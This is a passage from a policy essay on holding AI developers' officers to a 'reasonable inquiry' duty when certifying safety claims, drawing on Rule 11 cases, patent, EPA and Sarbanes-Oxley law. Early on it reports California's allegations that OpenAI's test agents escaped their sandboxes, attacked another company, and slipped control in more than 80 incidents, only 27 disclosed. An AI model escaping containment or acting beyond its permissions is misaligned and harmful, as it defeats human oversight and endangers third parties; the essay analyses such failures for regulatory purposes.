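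OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said OpenAI had taken steps since July that included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether any of the state's allegations are true.

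The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions, not SB 53. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. The older law also has advantages for the state, which need only show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive anybody. Nor does the state have to connect those statements to a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, which could be hard when the known loss is access to five datasets.

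The penalties are smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Bonta is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations. These could matter far more to the company than the fines.

Of the three disputes, a certification of inquiry might have made the most difference in this one. Whether a company isolates and monitors its experimental models is a question about its own computers. An officer can ask who has tried to break out of the sandbox, which tests nobody monitors and what the recent alerts show, without needing a forecast about biological weapons or a theory of how a model thinks.

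OpenAI's framework from May, two months before the attack, contains a claim of this sort. In a passage about protecting its models from insiders, OpenAI states, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". Egress means outgoing connections, so OpenAI was claiming that its models normally cannot reach the internet freely. "By default" allows exceptions, and the sentence may have been accurate about the company's usual settings. But an officer who had to certify it would have needed to find out how large the exceptions were and whether the sandbox worked.

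How much an officer's certification would have achieved depends on what OpenAI knew, which the parties dispute. If staff had seen signs of an escape and ignored them, the officer should have learned of them through a reasonable inquiry, at least for any claim signed after the signs appeared. If staff had missed the signs, the officer might have asked sensible questions, received reassuring answers and signed in good faith, making the certification valid even though the claim was wrong. In either case, certification might not have prevented the attack, because an officer who learned of a weakness could have softened the claim and let the testing continue.

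A certification could, however, have let the state act earlier. California sued four months after the agents had attacked another company, which exposed the weakness of the controls. Under a duty of inquiry, a regulator could have penalised OpenAI in June if the company had no evidence for its claims about containment, even if every agent had stayed in its sandbox, but the regulator would have had to think to ask for that evidence.

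The case also concerns omission. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may not count exactly the same kind of event, and a report can describe 27 incidents accurately while omitting others. As with the missing tiers, the gap could become a breach only if an officer certified that the list was complete or stated what it excluded.

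Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers has this much trouble learning what a developer knew, the regulator would need access to the record of the inquiry behind a certificate, as well as the certificate itself.

Four nonprofits had filed a broader suit on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they ask for an injunction and no money, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to control what they build. A certification would be nearly irrelevant to that argument, because the nonprofits open by quoting the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, agree with them, and object that the companies are continuing anyway.

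### Old tests and thin promises

A case at Google shows more clearly what a certification could do. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own findings, reports that a Google spokesperson told the group that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that the updated mode had been running on that new model all along.

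That inference may be wrong. But "the earlier tests cover this model" is an affirmative claim, and Google's engineers would know which model they had tested and which they had released. If Google had made the claim in a filing, an officer could have checked it in an afternoon. The additional evaluations, if Google had them, would probably have been a complete defence.

Claims of this kind deserve scrutiny because companies have a strong motive to make them. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a costly slowdown under that policy. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A personal duty to have evidence for such claims would at least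 add pressure in the opposite direction.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it, which Gallagher criticises for defining risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. With a framework like that, even a certificate of completeness would only confirm that the developer had reported everything it had agreed to report, and would not push it to promise more. Legislators who wanted more would have to set some of the framework's contents themselves.

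## What have courts accepted as a reasonable inquiry?

Courts have generally accepted an inquiry as reasonable if the signer checked the claims in the filing against the best evidence readily available. They haven't required certainty or every possible test. They have sanctioned signers who relied on a hunch, a colleague's word, or a look at a product only from a distance.

In a note that Justia reproduces, the committee that rewrote Rule 11 in 1983 gave judges some factors to consider: how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper took a plausible view of the law, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. It also told judges to avoid "the wisdom of hindsight" and to ask what was reasonable to believe when the signer submitted the paper.

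In *Gaiardo v. Ethyl* (1987), a federal appeals court repeated a commentator's remark that Rule 11's standard does not permit a "pure heart and empty head" defence.

Developers' most common defense would probably be lack of time. In *Garr*, Greenberg said a lawyer might be justified in filing after a thinner inquiry than usual if the client first visits the day before the deadline for suing. The lawyers in *Garr* had no such deadline, and Greenberg gave no weight to the suggestion that lawyers file class actions quickly to control them (the lead lawyer usually earns the largest share of the fees). By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse thin testing by pointing to a rival's launch date.

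### An hour on the telephone

*Business Guides v. Chromatic* shows how little work a reasonable inquiry may take. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors, called seeds, in them. It treated a seed in a competitor's directory as evidence of copying. In October 1986 it asked a federal court in California for an emergency order against Chromatic, a one-man company run out of a garage. Business Guides submitted sworn statements that Chromatic's directory contained ten seeds, and its president signed the application.

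Three days before the hearing, the judge's law clerk asked what was wrong with each of the ten listings. Business Guides withdrew three of them. This made the judge suspicious, so the clerk spent an hour calling the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no errors. The company's research director, who did not know about the calls, signed a new statement on the morning of the hearing. He had crossed out a fourth listing but still vouched for the other six.

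Business Guides first told the court that the mistakes were a coincidence, but later found the cause. A sales representative had compiled the list of seeds by comparing the printed directory with the businesses' questionnaires, and she had assumed that the questionnaires were right. Some questionnaires contained errors that proofreaders had corrected in the directory. The "seeds" were therefore accurate entries, and Chromatic's matching entries showed only that Chromatic had been accurate too. The tenth listing was for a business that didn't exist. Chromatic said that Business Guides had sent it the fake details, and Business Guides did not deny this.

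The judge dismissed the lawsuit and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66, the amount of Chromatic's legal expenses and costs. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold this ruling and the objective standard for client companies. Justice O'Connor reasoned that a client is often better placed than its lawyer to check the facts. She accepted that a reasonable inquiry for a client may differ from one for a lawyer, particularly on points of law.

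O'Connor also explained why the signature mattered. Business Guides had filed its papers under seal, so the judge had to assess them without hearing from Chromatic. The judge might have trusted them a little more because the company risked a sanction if they were baseless. A regulator who reads a confidential safety filing is in much the same position.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the dissenters, would have sanctioned a client only for bad faith. He feared that an objective standard would deter honest people from going to court, especially those who needed emergency orders and had little time to investigate. He also argued that judges know how careful a lawyer should be but have no similar expertise in how private companies work. That objection seems weak on these facts, since anybody could have made the telephone calls. It would be much stronger if a judge had to decide how many weeks of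 biological testing a competent AI laboratory would have done.

The drafters later moved closer to Kennedy's position. Since 1993 the rule has said that "an attorney or unrepresented party" makes the certification, so a represented company's signature probably would not have the same effect today. Legislators who wanted a developer's officers to certify its safety claims would have to say so expressly.

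### What patent lawyers must examine

Patent lawsuits are the closest comparison to testing a technical product before making statements about it. A patent ends with numbered "claims" that define the invention piece by piece. A product infringes a claim only if it contains every piece or an equivalent, so a company that sues is making a factual statement about how someone else's product works, often before it has had a chance to take one apart. Most appeals in these cases go to the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court.

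In *Judin v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 1997), Herbert Judin sued the government because he believed that bar code scanners in post offices used his patented way of focusing light to a tiny point. He and his lawyer had watched the scanners from a distance before suing. The patent covered only devices that had an optical fibre as the light source and a lens that was not quite spherical, and neither man knew whether the scanners had these parts. They had never asked the Postal Service or a manufacturer for a scanner to examine, although buying one would have cost very little compared with a lawsuit.

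The trial judge criticised this inquiry but declined to impose sanctions. The judge reasoned that Judin had misunderstood how much his patent covered, so a closer look at the scanners would probably not have stopped him from suing. An expert he consulted nearly two years after filing had also given him an arguable case. The Federal Circuit still found a clear violation, because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before the lawsuit and the expert's later work could not make up for an inadequate one.

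In the Federal Circuit's *View Engineering v. Robotic Vision Systems* (2000), Robotic Vision Systems had a better excuse for not examining the product. It accused View, a competitor that made machines for scanning computer chips, of infringing eight patents containing 120 claims, but had never had access to one of View's machines. It relied on the belief of a senior vice president, Howard Stern, who had more than fifty patents and had read View's advertising. Stern explained that a machine cost several hundred thousand dollars and that View would probably have refused to sell one to a competitor. View had also refused an inspection.

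These obstacles were real, but they did not excuse Robotic's law firm, which had done no analysis of its own. The Federal Circuit pointed out that the firm had four months in which it could have compared the 120 claims with what it already knew, hired an outside expert, asked Robotic's own sales staff about View's machines, or immediately sought a court order protecting View's secrets so that View could release documents. Within six weeks of receiving View's documents, Robotic withdrew five of the eight accusations. The firm had to pay $97,825.48. The judges added that a company bringing such a claim must be ready to show "exactly why it believed before filing" that it had a reasonable chance of success.

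Other companies have escaped sanctions after fairly modest inquiries. One was Q-Pharma, in the Federal Circuit's *Q-Pharma v. Andrew Jergens* (2004). It owned a patent on treating damaged tissue with an effective amount of Coenzyme Q10. Before suing, its lawyers studied the patent, obtained a sample of a Jergens skin lotion, and read the lotion's label and advertising, which promoted Q10's benefits for the skin. They did not have the lotion analysed. It turned out to contain no more than 0.00005% Q10 by weight, and Q-Pharma abandoned the lawsuit.

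The Federal Circuit agreed that Q-Pharma could have investigated more thoroughly but upheld the trial judge's refusal to sanction it. Q-Pharma had reasonably read its patent as setting no minimum amount of Q10, and had concluded that a chemical test would probably not change its analysis. The judges also thought Q-Pharma could reasonably believe what Jergens said about its own product.

This ruling was generous. Q-Pharma dropped its suit as soon as it learned the percentage, which suggests that a test would have changed its decision to sue. The ruling also depended on public statements by the opposing side, which had no reason to help Q-Pharma's case. A developer that certifies its own model as safe would rarely have such independent support.

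Access was a bigger problem in the Federal Circuit's *Intamin v. Magnetar Technologies* (2007), a patent dispute over magnetic roller coaster brakes. Intamin's patent depended on how the magnets were arranged, but Magnetar had sealed its magnets inside metal tubes. Intamin could not see their arrangement, and would have had great difficulty obtaining a brake and cutting it open. It had inspected and photographed the brakes on a roller coaster, read the public documents, consulted experts and compared what it learned with its patent. The trial judge first imposed sanctions, then reconsidered and found the inquiry reasonable. The Federal Circuit upheld the second decision, explaining that *Judin* had not created a general duty to obtain and dismantle a product.

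So a signer usually has to obtain the product if it is cheap and available, and may rely on other evidence if it is not. Even when expense or secrecy excuses the lack of a sample, the signer still has to do some analysis. The law firm Finnegan similarly concludes in a survey of these cases that the Federal Circuit has set no precise test, but consistently requires some analysis by the lawyers and does not require "perfect infringement evidence". Developers could seldom plead lack of access, since they own the models they describe, but they could still argue that a particular test was too expensive.

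Appeals judges ask only whether the trial judge abused their discretion, so the two favourable rulings, *Q-Pharma* and *Intamin*, show what a judge may accept, and a stricter judge might have required more. The requirements also vary with the type of lawsuit. Orange Book Blog's *Celgene and Novartis v. KV Pharm* (2008) reports that a New Jersey judge refused to apply the usual patent test to a case under the Hatch-Waxman Act, the federal law on generic drugs. That law normally gives a brand-name company 45 days to sue if it wants an automatic delay in a generic competitor's approval. An AI statute with short filing deadlines might need a similar allowance.

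### When a guess turns out to be right

Judge Jane Roth dissented from Greenberg's refusal to excuse lucky guesses, which she thought would cause more trouble than it prevented. Most such guesses are wrong, she argued, so judges could deter guessing almost as well by punishing only the wrong ones. She added that a baseless claim is often the best evidence of a poor investigation, and that without one a judge has to speculate about what the lawyer did. She also expected the ruling to encourage motions for sanctions, and noted that the defendants in *Garr* had prepared theirs before seeing the complaint. Three other judges on the court voted with her to rehear the case.

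Roth's point about deterrence works well enough in litigation, where an opponent has a strong incentive to expose a baseless claim. It works less well for safety filings, because if most wrong guesses go unnoticed, punishing the few that are discovered will not deter much guessing.

The patent rulings do not settle this disagreement. In *View Engineering*, the Federal Circuit quoted the Ninth Circuit's contrary view from *Keegan* but did not have to choose between the two views, because Robotic had not investigated its accusations and they were also baseless.

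### Relying on other people's work

No signer can check everything personally. Greenberg observed that a lawyer may rely on witnesses to an accident, since nobody can repeat the accident. But Levin and Sklar could easily have looked at Malone's documents, most or all of which were public. They had even accused U.S. Healthcare of filing false quarterly reports without claiming to have read them. Greenberg also saw some value in duplicating the work, because a second lawyer might reach a different conclusion from the same material.

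Relying on an expert is not always enough. Judin knew a great deal about optical scanners, but his lawyer still acted unreasonably by showing him what the Federal Circuit called "blind deference", without finding out whether he knew the two facts on which the accusation depended.

A warning sign also changes what is reasonable. The magistrate in *Business Guides* excused the company's law firm for its first filing because an experienced client had told it that the matter was urgent. But he did not excuse the firm's failure to check the other seven seeds after a few minutes' work had ruled out three of the ten. The firm escaped a sanction at that stage only because it had dissolved and Chromatic dropped its motion against it. An officer who signs a safety filing could probably rely on the company's scientists in the same way, but not after learning that several of their results were wrong.

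### Citations invented by AI

Since 2023 judges have applied the same standard to lawyers who use chatbots for legal research. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger's lawyers filed a brief, written with ChatGPT's help, opposing an airline's motion. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that nine of the cases they cited did not exist. One lawyer had used the chatbot, and a colleague had signed the brief without reading the cases. The lawyers made things worse by trying to hide where the citations had come from. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

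The fine did not stop other lawyers from doing the same. In 2025 a federal judge in New York called the problem an "epidemic". Rodriguez found that judges had fined individual lawyers between $250 and $7,500, and also ordered training, told lawyers to notify their clients, referred them to disciplinary authorities or removed them from the case. In a few cases judges made the lawyers pay the other side's fees and costs.

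Two rulings from 2025 show how judges have treated lawyers who relied on someone else's AI research. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a brief cited eight cases that did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had used the AI tool $3,000, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the brief without checking it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, one law firm gave another an outline that a lawyer had prepared with AI, and the second firm put the outline's citations into a brief without anyone at either firm checking them. The retired judge overseeing the dispute, who wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him, found about nine errors and ordered the firms to pay roughly $31,000.

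A 2026 Tennessee case focused more on evidence of checking. In *A Policy Is Not Evidence*, Kavalir (2026) describes how opponents of the Reaves Law Firm complained that one of its motions contained invented quotations and unsupported arguments. The firm responded with two more filings, which its opponents said had the same faults. The court ordered the firm to identify any steps it had taken to verify its cases. The firm produced an internal email about mandatory AI training, sent by one person to two others, but no evidence that any training had taken place. It also said that its general counsel had left. The court held the firm responsible and sanctioned it.

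Kavalir, a lawyer and accountant, concludes that a firm with records of its checking would have been in a much better position, even though the citations would still have been fake. That seems right, and it fits the court's demand in *View Engineering* that the signer explain what they believed before filing. The records need not become public, since the 1983 committee noted that signers do not have to reveal privileged communications to justify a filing and that a judge can inspect sensitive documents in private.

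Some judges have declined to sanction lawyers who unwittingly used invented cases, partly because some courts require bad faith when the judge raises the issue without a motion from the other side. Those courts follow the 1993 committee's notes, which suggest reserving sanctions in that situation for conduct akin to contempt of court. Rodriguez wants to remove the bad-faith requirement. A version of Rule 11 for AI developers should probably omit it too, because a regulator would usually be acting on its own initiative and would otherwise have to prove that an officer meant to mislead it.

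Scholars disagree about how well Rule 11 suits AI tools. Jessica Gunder, whose work Rodriguez discusses, doubts that it can deal with invented cases, citing procedural hurdles and the window for correcting filings. She expected courts to sanction only lawyers who knowingly made false statements or ignored obvious facts, but many judges have since sanctioned unintentional errors. Raymond Brescia thinks sanctions will deter some misuse but would also require lawyers to disclose in advance that they used AI. Rodriguez would keep Rule 11 but end the correction window for invented authorities.

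Greaves (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Limits of the Reasonable Inquiry*. She argues that lawyers cannot judge a generative model's reliability by the methods they use for other new technologies, that errors made with AI disrupt the usual ways of assigning blame, and that nobody can examine the model's reasoning afterwards. She adds that even if an inquiry were possible, there is no consensus on what would make it reasonable.

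This objection is not very persuasive for citations. A lawyer can look up a case without understanding how ChatGPT works, just as the law clerk in *Business Guides* could telephone a business without knowing how the directory was compiled. Greaves's argument is stronger when the signer cannot independently check the answer. That can happen with safety claims, because no database records what a new model can do, and the tests may be unreliable.

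### Five principles for judging model evaluations

The cases support five principles that a judge or regulator could apply to the testing behind a safety claim:

1. Judge the inquiry by what the signer knew, or could have found out, at the time of signing. A bad outcome does not prove that the testing was inadequate. Courts disagree about whether a good outcome excuses inadequate testing, but for safety filings it should not.

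2. Expect the signer to have examined the product itself if that was possible at a reasonable cost, and to have compared the results with each part of the claim. If some evidence was out of reach, the signer should have used the next best evidence.

3. Do not require every possible test. If the developer skipped an obvious one, ask why it thought, before signing, that the result would not change the claim.

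4. Let the signer rely on people who were better placed to know the facts, provided that the signer looked at the important parts of their work. If some of that work proved wrong, the signer should have checked the rest.

5. Ask for evidence of what the developer checked before signing, preferably in records from the time. A policy that promises careful testing does not show that anybody did it.

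## Which regulators already require a certificate of inquiry, and what did it change?

The US Patent and Trademark Office, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) all require people to certify documents filed outside court. The Patent Office took its wording from Rule 11. The EPA requires a senior manager to vouch for a plant's pollution reports, and the SEC requires a company's top two officers to vouch for its accounts. It is hard to tell whether these certificates made filings more accurate. Company accounts seem to have improved after a 2002 law introduced the SEC's certificate, but that law also brought stricter audits, and researchers who tried to isolate the effect of a signature have reached conflicting results.

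| | Patent Office (37 CFR 11.18) | Clean Air Act permits (40 CFR 70.5(d)) | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | Anyone who presents a paper, lawyer or not | A "responsible official", usually a senior manager | Chief executive and chief financial officer |
| What they certify | Factual claims have evidentiary support, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" | The document is "true, accurate, and complete", after "reasonable inquiry" | To their knowledge, the report contains no material untruth or misleading omission, and they have evaluated the company's controls |
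| Penalty | The office can strike the paper, give it less weight, end the proceedings or bar the filer | Civil penalties for each day of violation; prison for knowing falsehoods | Civil penalties and bans from running public companies; prison for knowingly signing a false companion certificate |
| How breaches come to light | An examiner becomes suspicious, or a rival attacks the patent in court | Inspections, monitoring records, employees and accidents | Auditors, whistleblowers, corrected accounts and bankruptcies |

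### The Patent Office's copy of Rule 11

eCFR's *Signature and certificate for correspondence filed in the Office* gives the patent rule in full, and a lawyer would recognise most of it. The four things that a filer certifies after inquiry are Rule 11's four, with small changes of wording. But the rule covers every party who presents a paper, including an inventor or company that files without a lawyer. It also attaches a second certificate, under which the filer acknowledges that knowing falsehoods are a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001. A single submission therefore exposes a liar to prosecution and a careless filer to milder sanctions. An AI statute could combine the two in the same way.

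The USPTO's manual for examiners, *Representations to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, describes the office's inquiry requirement as identical to Rule 11's. It quotes a 1988 appeals ruling, *Hays v. Sony*, which treated the requirement as a ban on negligence. Under that ruling, how much a signer must investigate depends on the time available and the likelihood that more work would turn up something important, and the signer need not take steps that cost more than they are worth. If a regulator applied this test to a claim about biological weapons, even an expensive experiment could be justified, because an error could be so harmful.

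The manual is lenient about relying on others, though. A patent lawyer who passes on facts from a client meets the duty without questioning the client, as long as the lawyer knows of nothing that contradicts those facts. If an AI regulator adopted that reading, an officer could sign whatever the company's safety team sent up, provided nobody had told the officer about any problems. Courts were stricter with the lawyers in *Garr* and *Judin*.

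The manual makes an exception for conclusive statements. An applicant who missed a deadline can sometimes revive an application by stating that the entire delay was unintentional, and a lawyer who makes that statement must look into what happened. By contrast, an applicant has no duty to search for earlier inventions before applying. The office has in effect decided how much checking it expects for each kind of statement. "The model cannot help build a biological weapon" is about as conclusive as a statement can be, so by this logic it would need an inquiry.

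The US Patent and Trademark Office does not routinely check whether filers have complied with its certification rule. A suspicious examiner can have the file sent to a senior official, and the director decides on any sanction. In December 2021 the office used the rule against Shenzhen Huanyi, a Chinese firm that filed trademark applications in bulk. It ended proceedings on more than 15,000 applications after finding that the firm had supplied false information and broken the rules on who may enter a signature. Because the case involved large-scale fakery, it is weak evidence of how the office would treat an honest filer who had not inquired thoroughly enough.

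Rivals do more of the policing, because a company sued for infringement can search the patent's history for false statements and escape the patent altogether if it proves that the applicant intended to deceive the patent office. In *General Electro Music v. Samick* (1994), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling of this kind. The applicant's lawyer had asked for early examination and falsely told the office that a careful search for earlier inventions had been made. That false statement about the inquiry itself made the whole patent unenforceable. California's safety filings do not give a developer any permission, so the state has nothing comparable to take away.

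Nobody appears to have measured whether patent papers became more accurate. The manual does record that the certificate, which every paper now carries, allowed the office to drop several older rules that made people verify their statements separately.

### A pollution certificate and a corn mill

Large sources of air pollution in the United States need an operating permit, which a state usually issues under EPA rules. eCFR's *Permit applications* requires a responsible official to certify that, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry", the application and later reports are true, accurate and complete. This goes further than Rule 11, which requires only some evidence for a claim. The word "complete" would also have mattered in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

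Two other parts of the regulation would be useful in an AI law. An applicant who discovers an error or omission must promptly correct it, without waiting for a challenge. The applicant must also describe the test methods, monitoring and record-keeping behind any claim that it complies, which lets the regulator see how it reached that conclusion.

The prosecution of managers at Didion Milling, a corn processor in Wisconsin, shows how the certificate works in practice. Didion's permit required it to monitor its baghouses, large filters that catch grain dust before it reaches the air. Workers had to record the pressure drop across each filter, a sign of how well it was working. The reading had to stay between 1.5 and 8 inches, though it could occasionally fall as low as 0.5. According to St. Eve's 2025 opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago, *United States v. Shawn Mesner*, workers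 wrote "2" when the gauge showed less than 2 and "8" when it showed more than 8.

Some of those entries did not hide a pressure violation, since a true reading of 1.7 would have been within the limit, but the permit also required accurate records. Joseph Winch, the environmental manager, prepared a compliance certificate for January to June 2017 that did not mention the false readings, and Derrick Clark, the vice president of operations, signed it.

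Clark argued on appeal that there was too little evidence to convict him of falsifying the certificate. St. Eve answered that Clark could not escape liability just because someone else had drafted it, since he had attested to its accuracy after reasonable inquiry. The jury had seen an email Clark received in March 2017 instructing mill superintendents to stop writing "2" for lower readings. Winch also testified that he had alerted Clark to the data. Sorting the spreadsheet would have shown "hundreds of occurrences of a 2 or an 8" and no readings outside that range.

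Clark received two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Corn Milling Company Officials Sentenced to Federal Prison*. The sentence covered other crimes besides the false certificate, including misleading statements to workplace safety investigators. Didion pleaded guilty to falsifying its environmental and cleaning logs and had to pay a $1 million fine and $10.25 million in restitution.

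The restitution went to victims of an explosion at the mill on May 31, 2017, which killed five workers. Federal workplace safety officials exposed the false records while investigating the explosion, and referred the company for prosecution. State environmental inspectors had visited earlier in May and looked at the baghouse logs. Winch later emailed them copies after removing the yellow highlighting that marked each "2" and "8" in the 2017 spreadsheet. Didion had a permit, a certificate, a log and an inspection, but the prosecution began only after the explosion. Nobody showed that the false pressure readings caused it.

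The case is also less helpful on reasonable inquiry than St. Eve's reference to it suggests, because prosecutors had to prove that Clark knew the certificate was false. A vice president who had never asked about the logs or received the email would probably have escaped conviction, though the company could still have faced civil penalties. An AI regulator that wanted to punish failure to check would need a civil penalty that did not depend on knowledge.

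### Chief executives and their accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify, for every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no material untruth or misleading omission.

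The officers certify that they have taken particular steps, and the phrase "reasonable inquiry" does not appear. They are responsible for internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and must have designed those controls so that important information reaches them. They must also have evaluated the controls recently, reported their conclusions, and told the auditors about significant weaknesses. A list like this gives an officer less room to argue about what was reasonable. It works because companies and auditors already know fairly well what a control over inventory or cash looks like.

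In a case against two officers of QSGI, a computer equipment company in Florida, the SEC (2014) alleged that the company's annual report for 2008 falsely said that its chief executive, Marc Sherman, had taken part in assessing its internal controls. Sales and warehouse staff in Minnesota often removed goods from inventory without recording it. According to the SEC, Sherman and the finance chief, Edward Cummings, hid this from the auditors and had some transactions booked up to a week early so that QSGI could borrow more from its main creditor.

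Cummings settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreeing to pay $23,000 and accept a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The SEC then sanctioned Sherman as well (*In the Matter of Marc Sherman*, 2015). *SEC Charges Corporate Officers with Fraud*, an analysis for the law firm Ropes & Gray by O'Connor, Zatylny and colleagues (2014), called the SEC's theory of fraud novel because it included the allegation that Sherman had misrepresented his own part in the evaluation.

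That allegation is about as close as securities enforcement comes to Rule 11. The SEC could show that Sherman had skipped the assessment without showing that a warehouse count was wrong. But it charged both men with misleading people, and it had evidence that they knew of the problems. QSGI had filed for bankruptcy five years before the charges, so the case did little for anyone who had relied on the 2008 report.

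The heaviest penalties apply to a separate certificate. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* requires the same two officers to certify that each report complies with securities law. An officer who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. In 2005 a jury acquitted the first chief executive tried under it, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Severe penalties for knowing misconduct are of limited use when an executive can plausibly say that subordinates hid the truth.

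### The investigation defence and WorldCom

When a company sells new shares or bonds, it files a registration statement describing its business and finances. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, if that statement is materially false, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed it and the underwriters (the banks that sold the securities). The company has almost no defence. To avoid liability, the others must prove that they made a "reasonable investigation" and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. The standard of reasonableness is how a prudent person would manage their own property.

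A director or bank does not have to investigate accounts that an auditor has certified. They only have to show that they did not believe the accounts were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

A lawsuit over WorldCom, a telephone company, tested how far that protection goes. WorldCom sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 while hiding billions of dollars in costs, mainly fees for using other companies' networks. When bondholders sued, the banks that had underwritten the bonds replied that WorldCom's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the annual accounts. In December 2004 Judge Denise Cote refused to dismiss the claims against the banks. WorldCom had reported noticeably lower network costs, relative to revenue, than AT&T and Sprint. Cote held that a jury could treat this as a red flag, a warning sign that would end the banks' right to rely on the auditor. The banks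 settled for about $6 billion in total, some before her ruling.

An AI officer could face a similar warning. Suppose an outside laboratory reported that a new model was worse than its predecessor at planning dangerous experiments but much better at every other kind of biology. The laboratory might be right, but an officer who knew about the difference would have reason to ask whether the testers had enough time, or whether the model had refused to answer, before signing a claim that relied on their work.

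Under Section 11, unlike under a certification of inquiry, nobody has to prove they investigated unless the statement was false. The exception in California's SB 53 is similar. Banks investigate anyway, because bond buyers who lose money have a strong reason to look for falsehoods and can recover enormous sums. People endangered by an unsupported claim about an AI model may never learn that it was unsupported, and SB 53 gives them no right to recover anything if they do.

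### Did company accounts improve?

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) studied how American companies managed their reported profits between 1987 and 2005. Companies' use of accruals, the bookkeeping estimates that determine when income and costs are counted, to adjust profits rose steadily until 2002 and fell sharply after Sarbanes-Oxley. As this fell, companies made more use of business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach their profit targets. Some of the manipulation may have shifted from accruals to decisions that an auditor could not object to.

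Comparing the years before and after Sarbanes-Oxley cannot isolate the effect of officers' certificates, because other changes would have made companies more careful anyway. The law also created a national board to oversee auditors, strengthened company audit committees and, in section 404, required tests of internal controls. Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, and executives had watched prosecutors pursue their peers.

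Peter Iliev (2010) isolated the effect of the section 404 tests, which at first applied only to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. Iliev compared companies just above that line with companies just below it. Those above it reported more cautious earnings, and their audit fees roughly doubled. Companies on both sides had been signing section 302 certificates since 2002, so the tests changed reporting in a way that the signature alone had not. The comparison cannot show whether the signature had its own effect, because every company in it had to sign.

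John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to the Act.

An SEC order in June 2002 came close to testing the effect of a certificate alone. A month before Congress passed the Act, the SEC ordered the top officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found no significant reaction in share prices, whether or not a company's officers certified on time. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose when their chief executives certified. Banks are unusually hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a sworn statement.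 AI developers are also hard to assess, so Hirtle's result is the more encouraging one for certifying safety claims. But share prices reflect what investors believed, and neither study measured whether anyone had checked the accounts more carefully.

From 2009 British law required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name, not just the firm's. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that afterwards companies adjusted their profits less, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons for caution, but Carcello and Li also compared British companies with companies elsewhere in Europe. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) found no clear change in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) also found no clear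 change when American firms had to start naming the partner, a weaker requirement than a signature.

These studies are the most relevant to an AI certificate because a professional was already responsible for the work and the law added that person's name. They suggest that a personal signature might make people more careful, but their results are too inconsistent for a legislator to count on that effect.

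### Experiments on honesty pledges

For several years the best-known evidence about signatures came from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues, which reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. In its largest experiment, with about 13,500 car insurance policies, customers who signed first appeared to report driving about 10% more miles, which would have raised their premiums. Some government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

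In 2020 the five original authors and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or in a close repeat, with 1,235 people, of one of the original experiments. The following year the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in the insurance experiment, and the journal retracted the paper.

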